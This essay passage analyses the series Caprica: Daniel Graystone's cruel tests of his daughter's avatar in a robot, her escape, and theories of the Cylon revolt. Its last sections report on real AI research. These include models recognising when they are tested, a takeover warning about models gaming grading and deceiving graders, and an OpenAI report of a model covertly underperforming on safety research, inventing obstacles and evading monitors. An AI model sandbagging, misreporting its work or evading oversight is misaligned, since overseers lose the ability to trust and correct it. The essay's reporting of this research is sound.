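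In 1959, the psychologist David Lykken devised a test for a similar problem, detecting guilty knowledge. The examiner reads out several possible details of a crime, only one of them correct, and checks whether the suspect's body responds more strongly to the correct one. An innocent person has no reason to react to that detail more than to the others. Daniel could have told the robot five versions of the house fire, four of them false, and timed its hand movements. Instead, he tells the avatar exactly how she gave herself away and then moves on to threats.

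Tests for feeling in real AI systems have mostly faced the opposite problem, which Birch calls the gaming problem: a model can reproduce the signs of feeling without having any. *Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?* (2024), by Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street, Birch and colleagues, examines models' choices instead of their descriptions of themselves. The method comes from research on animals such as hermit crabs, which will put up with a stronger electric shock before leaving a shell they prefer. The models played a game for points, and the instructions stated that the highest-scoring option would also bring pain of a certain intensity. Several models took the points when the stated pain was mild and gave them up once it passed a threshold. But the pain existed only as words in the instructions, and human writing is full of people making such trade-offs, so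 the result does not establish that the models felt anything. Recent models can also often recognize when they are being tested, and may behave differently because of it. The avatar hides the signs of feeling instead of imitating them, and a tester who expects only imitation would miss her.

### Judging Daniel

Diane Winston, writing alongside Jenkins, suggested that being human might mean being able to empathize with another's suffering, and she was unsure whether Daniel met that definition. She found the ring of fire almost unbearable to watch. She acknowledged that Daniel might simply be unable to see a person in the machine that towers over him. Bureau 42 raised the same possibility but also called the avatar "needlessly stubborn".

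But Daniel understands her feelings. He chooses fire because he knows precisely what it will do to her, and he lacks the concern that should have stopped him. Not seeing her as a person is a poor excuse, because he lights the gasoline when he is surest that she is there. His tests are pointless unless she is in the robot, and in that case he is tormenting his daughter. He could have kept talking to her, or offered her something she wanted, such as a way out of the robot.

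Jusino was more forgiving. She said the tests felt like watching child abuse, but pointed out that Daniel keeps to limits. The fire will burn itself out, the gun is harmless, and he weeps as he pleads with the avatar. These limits protect the robot and the dog much better than they protect the avatar. A mock execution is cruel even though nobody dies, because the victim does not know the gun is harmless. Daniel is counting on the avatar not knowing this, although she does.

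Levinson (2010), in *Caprica 1.8*, did not admire Daniel's methods either, but argued that Zoe owes him something, since Daniel did not set the bomb and his holobands and robots allowed her to go on living after it. Levinson believes that a human kind of intelligence needs a body that moves through the world, so he also sympathized with Daniel's claim to have done her a favor by taking her out of a virtual playground. The argument for a debt has some merit, as the avatar would not exist without the holoband. But the first Zoe made her, and Daniel took her out of V-world without asking. Even if she owes him gratitude, it is hard to see why she should repay it by giving herself up when he is threatening her. She might more plausibly owe her parents some relief from their grief. One of Jusino's readers found it cold of her to let them mourn when she could tell them that she still existed in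 some form.

Reviewers were divided on the episode as drama. Slant Magazine thought it showed much of what was wrong with the series, because it kept leaving an interesting plot for a weaker one. Early on, the magazine had expected Joseph to be the more interesting father, but by now it preferred Daniel. The A.V. Club gave the episode an A and ranked both fathers' stories among the best things in the *Battlestar* universe, though it wished the writers had actually killed the dog. In 2025, Inverse called the tests an extreme version of those in *Blade Runner* and judged that Daniel loses his own humanity in trying to prove his daughter's. It thought the story made perfect sense but was very hard to watch, and saw this as one reason *Caprica* never quite caught on, since almost all its characters behave too badly to like.

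The A.V. Club interpreted the tests as a story about a father who can't let go. Daniel wants back the daughter he understood, before she grew up and began keeping secrets, and the avatar is like a teenager who has shut herself in her bedroom. This reading explains why he gets angrier the longer she stays silent and why he keeps appealing to her early childhood. It fits the avatar's situation less well, because Daniel exposes her to fire and can switch her off.

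## From Zoe's escape to the Cylon revolt

Daniel's mistake about the blanks nearly destroys the avatar. In "End of Line", first shown a week later on 26 March 2010, the military loses patience with him. Colonel Sasha Patel knows that he depends on a stolen chip and, according to The A.V. Club, gives him a week instead of a month to deliver 100,000 robots. Philomon wants to draw up a psychological profile of the U-87's oddities so that new chips can reproduce them, but this would take weeks, so Daniel orders him to wipe the chip. As quoted in Battlestar Wiki's *End of Line*, Daniel shouts that the robot is "definitely not a person" and is no different from a fancy cell phone. The avatar hears all of it. Daniel probably wouldn't have given the order if he still thought his daughter might be in the robot, but he had dismissed that possibility because she fired at the dog.

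The tests have affected the robot, which flinches when Drew lights a cigarette near it. Daniel was looking for this kind of involuntary reaction and could have used it, but the technicians put it down to a fault.

### The escape

Lacy has found a crate that can reach Gemenon, but it can't leave for at least a week. The avatar has only Philomon left to ask. As he apologizes to the robot and prepares to wipe it, she tells him that she is "Rachel", the name she has used on their dates, and that she is trapped. He shouts for help, and she pins him to the wall, begging. He repeats what he told her in V-world, that he doesn't care what she looks like. When she lets him go, he rushes to a terminal and sets off the alarm. She shoves him away from it with the robot's strength, and he flies headfirst into a column and dies.

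Viewers disagreed about how much harm she meant to do to Philomon, the one technician who had been kind to the robot. According to Caprica Wiki's *End of Line*, she forgot the robot's strength in her alarm. The A.V. Club called her enraged, and the Los Angeles Times wrote "accidentally (probably?)". The scene suggests an accident. She has just pinned him and let him go, and the alarm is already ringing when she pushes him. Although she has learned to judge a gun's weight with the robot's hand, she hasn't learned how hard the robot can push. The A.V. Club's reviewer half wished the scene had shown only the robot and not Torresani, so that viewers would feel Philomon's horror.

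The avatar steals a company van and rams the gates. The military follows her by air, under orders not to destroy the prototype, until she drives into a roadblock at full speed. The van flips and explodes.

In the same episode, Amanda works out that Daniel was behind the theft in which two people died, and she jumps from a bridge but survives. Joseph finally finds Tamara's copy, who tells him that following her is killing him. She shoots herself, which does her no lasting harm, and then shoots him so that he can never return to the game.

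### How the Cylons go on sale

Patel hands the contract and Daniel's company to Daniel's rival, Vergis. By "Unvanquished" (5 October 2010), set three weeks later, Vergis has become the first to mass-produce working Cylons. Xander secretly tells Daniel about them, and Battlestar Wiki's *Unvanquished* describes them as "non-sentient but fully functional". The series doesn't explain how Vergis got them to work. He had told Daniel that the chip never worked, so either he was lying or he needed Daniel's robot to go with it.

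Vergis orders the burned U-87 melted down, but Xander quietly puts it in a crate. The avatar is no longer in the robot. She turns up in New Cap City with a sword, and like Tamara's copy she can't be killed there. The episode also doesn't explain how she got out of a chip that nobody could copy. Battlestar Wiki's *Here Be Dragons* compares her to the humanoid Cylons of the later series, whose minds pass to a new body when the old one dies, and suggests that the crash sent her over the network into V-world. If so, she was less tied to one body than Daniel's engineers believed.

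Daniel wins his company back with help from the Ha'la'tha. In exchange, he offers the syndicate a new product, avatars of the dead for people who miss them. He tries to negotiate with Vergis, who instead tricks Daniel into killing him.

In February's "There Is Another Sky", Daniel had saved his position by presenting the U-87 to his board as the first of a new workforce, tireless and unquestioning. The Los Angeles Times asked whether anyone in the Colonies had ever seen a movie about this sort of thing. The early customers, however, mostly want killers rather than workers. In "False Labor", Sam Adama uses a Cylon to wipe out a rival gang, and it reports to him with "by your command", the catchphrase of the Cylons in the original 1978 *Battlestar Galactica*.

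 The Los Angeles Times thought this might be the first real field test of a Cylon, leaving the avatar aside.

Meanwhile, the head of the syndicate, known as the Guatrau, is smuggling Cylons to other planets. The best customer is the Soldiers of the One. According to Caprica Wiki's *Blowback*, a Cylon at the group's training camp on Gemenon shoots the recruits who failed an initiation test. Daniel later agrees to supply Cylons to rebels on Tauron as well, in return for his life.

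Lacy is among the recruits because Clarice sent her to the camp. When an officer orders a Cylon to shoot someone, Lacy tells it to stand down. It obeys her and ignores everyone else. According to Battlestar Wiki's *Lacy Rand*, she slips into the temple where the robots are stored because she suspects that the Cylon that obeyed her is the avatar. It follows her commands but doesn't acknowledge being Zoe. The camp's leaders decide that anyone with such power over the robots must die, but the other recruits kill the leaders first, and Lacy wakes all the stored Cylons.

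### The finale

Clarice has found a backup of the first Zoe's program and wants to use it to build a virtual heaven. Under her plan, called Apotheosis ("becoming a god"), her followers will blow up a crowded stadium, killing about 30,000 people, and the bombers will wake in that heaven as avatars.

By this time the avatar is gradually returning to her parents. They have hunted her through a forest she created in V-world, then given up and waited for her in a virtual copy of their house. In "Here Be Dragons", Clarice and two of her husbands break into the real house to kill Daniel and Amanda. The avatar returns to the damaged U-87, beats one of the husbands to death with its broken arm and says she is Zoe. Daniel then offers to build her a better body, and Amanda wants it to have skin. The avatar replies "Skinjob", coining the word humans in *Battlestar Galactica* use as an insult.

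In "Apotheosis", Daniel uses a laptop to control squads of Cylons and drops them into the stadium, where they kill all but one of the bombers in time. The last bomber's explosion does limited damage. The avatar goes to Clarice's heaven and argues that if people expect paradise whatever they do, they will treat the real worlds as a game like New Cap City. When Clarice protests that God wants this, the avatar replies, "I am God," and destroys the heaven.

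Battlestar Wiki's *Apotheosis* describes the closing sequence, "The Shape of Things to Come", which jumps ahead five years. Cylons work on building sites and walk dogs, and the city has put up a monument to the Cylons that saved the stadium. A talk-show host jokes to Daniel about his niece bringing home a Cylon fiancé. Daniel answers that Cylons are "simply tools, nothing more" and that it is foolish to see human qualities in them. Amanda and the avatar watch the interview in V-world. The blog Cathyleaves (2011) points out that Daniel is selling a product, and that he then goes home to build his daughter the kind of body the host joked about.

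Joseph has a new son, Bill, named after William, the boy the Guatrau's men killed; Bill will grow up to command the *Galactica*. Clarice, who has somehow escaped punishment, preaches to Cylon workers in a virtual church, and the avatar sits among them, smiling. Clarice travels to Gemenon to ask the head of the monotheist church to recognize the "differently sentient". Lacy now holds that position and, with U-87s standing behind her, tells Clarice to kneel. Finally, the avatar rises from a tank in a body that looks like the first Zoe's, with machinery under the skin. In the last line of the series, taken from her sermon, Clarice prophesies that humanity's children will "rise and crush the ones who first gave them life", the answer Barr had proposed to the riddle at Mysteries.

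### The cancellation and the unmade second season

Most Americans could not have seen any of this in 2010, because Syfy canceled the series on 27 October, the day after "False Labor" aired, and pulled the last five episodes. Lapreziosa (2026), in *Battlestar Galactica's Underrated Prequel Series Was Canceled After Just One Season*, puts the average audience at under a million. The Canadian channel Space kept to its schedule and showed the finale on 30 November. The five episodes came out on DVD in December, and Syfy showed them in a marathon on 4 January 2011.

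Battlestar Wiki reports that the executive producer Kevin Murphy, in a DVD commentary recorded before the cancellation, said the second season would explore what followed from the closing sequence. Cathyleaves guessed that the producers had added the sequence because the series was ending, but Murphy's comment suggests that they meant it to set up later stories.

Murphy described that story in a 2011 interview with a fan site, but none of it was filmed. Gizmodo's *Caprica season 2 would have seen Zoe Graystone meeting one of the Final Five* quotes him at length. Daniel and Amanda would have struggled to make the avatar's new body convincing, and she would have given up and retreated deep into V-world. There she would have met Tyrol, fishing from a pier. He was to be one of the Final Five, a group of much older humanoid Cylons traveling toward the Colonies. He would have given her a fishing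 lure that turned out to be the code her parents needed.

Retro Phase Shift's *What Could Have Been* (2014) gives a fuller, second-hand account. With the Colonies on the edge of war, Clarice would have campaigned for Cylon rights from planet to planet, while the avatar would have come to hate being a Cylon and fought the monotheist robots on the human side. Retro Phase Shift also says that Clarice and Lacy would have married, but can't explain why. Battlestar Wiki quotes Murphy's phrase, "an awkward marriage of convenience", which sounds like a figure of speech. Daniel would have joined forces with the church's deposed leader to prevent a robot uprising.

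### What *Battlestar Galactica* had already settled

The 2003 miniseries opens with text explaining that humans created the Cylons to make life easier, and then "the day came when the Cylons decided to kill their masters". A long war ended in an armistice, and the Cylons left. The episode "No Exit" (2009) added that the robots already believed in one God and were trying to make bodies of flesh when the Final Five arrived during the war. The Five persuaded them to stop fighting in exchange for help making the bodies.

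*Caprica* fits this history fairly well. It includes the Cylons' labor and religion, and Tyrol's lure would have explained how the avatar could have a humanlike body years before the Five arrived. The body in the finale is cruder, a machine covered in skin. But the broadcast story ends with a sermon, and *Blood & Chrome*, the next prequel, takes place in the tenth year of the war. No series shows how the fighting starts, or how robots that Xander considered non-sentient came to attend church.

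### Four explanations of the revolt

Henry Jenkins saw a motive for revenge in "Ghosts in the Machine", and the ring of fire scene makes that reading understandable. But Daniel torments only one robot with one mind in it, and no scene shows that the mass-produced Cylons on the building sites remember what he did. The avatar does remember, yet she saves his life and lets him build her a body. If Murphy's plans had gone ahead, she would have fought against the rebels. Her smile in Clarice's church could suggest that she sides with them, but it is weak evidence, and she had wrecked Clarice's virtual heaven five years earlier.

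Perhaps the Cylons inherited Zoe's character. The best evidence is their obedience to Lacy, since they have no other reason to prefer a teenage recruit to their registered controllers. Cathyleaves concluded that there is "a piece of Zoe" in every Cylon. The series never shows anyone copying that piece, though, and Daniel had wanted clean chips to get rid of it. The robots on Gemenon seem to have inherited Zoe's loyalty to her best friend. If they have her anger too, it doesn't stop them from shooting recruits and gangsters on command. Her faith is a more likely inheritance, given what *Battlestar Galactica* had established about the robots' religion, but they could equally have got that from Clarice.

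Clarice is the only person on screen who calls for an uprising. She tells the Cylons that they are alive because they can ask whether they are. This is close to Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" and has the same limitation. It can reassure the thinker but proves nothing to anyone else, since a recording can ask the question too. She then promises them equal rights and, with no step in between, the crushing of their makers. Battlestar Wiki doubts that she means extermination, because she wants an alliance with a human church and calls everyone God's children. She gives the Cylons a leader and a prophecy, but their coming to hear her suggests that they were already dissatisfied with something.

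Servitude is the obvious candidate for the cause of the revolt. It is the only one of these causes that every Cylon shares, and the miniseries implies it with the word "masters". The scholars King and Hutnyk, in a chapter on Marx and *Battlestar Galactica*, describe the war as the return of once servile machines whose makers had tried to restrict their autonomy and rights. Daniel had pitched the Cylons to his board as workers who would never object, and Clarice tells her congregation that the Cylons will no longer be slaves or property.

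Still, servitude becomes a grievance only for a being that minds it, which a dishwasher does not, so servitude alone doesn't explain the revolt. Karel Čapek saw this problem in *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labor. His robots work without complaint until a scientist secretly makes some of them more like people, and those robots lead the revolt. In *Caprica*, whatever passed from the avatar to the production line could have had the same effect. She would have needed to pass on only the capacity for a grudge, not a grudge itself, because the Colonies gave the Cylons reasons to hold one.

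### AI risk without resentment

Current arguments that AI systems could seize control do not depend even on that capacity. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A system that pursues scores has a reason to deceive the people who grade it, and eventually to stop them from interfering. Freeing the Cylons might have prevented their war, but treating an AI system well would not fix a badly chosen reward.

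*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) offers a closer parallel to the avatar's silence. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research, against about 16 percent when it was framed as research on making models more capable. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. Daniel also faces a system that does not show everything it can do, but he has no matched tasks to compare. The parallel does not extend to motive. The avatar hides by obeying perfectly, she explains her reasons to Lacy, and the audience knows that she is frightened. OpenAI found that the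 gap grew during reinforcement learning, but not exactly what caused it, and an association with ethical doubts is not evidence of fear or of a wish to escape.
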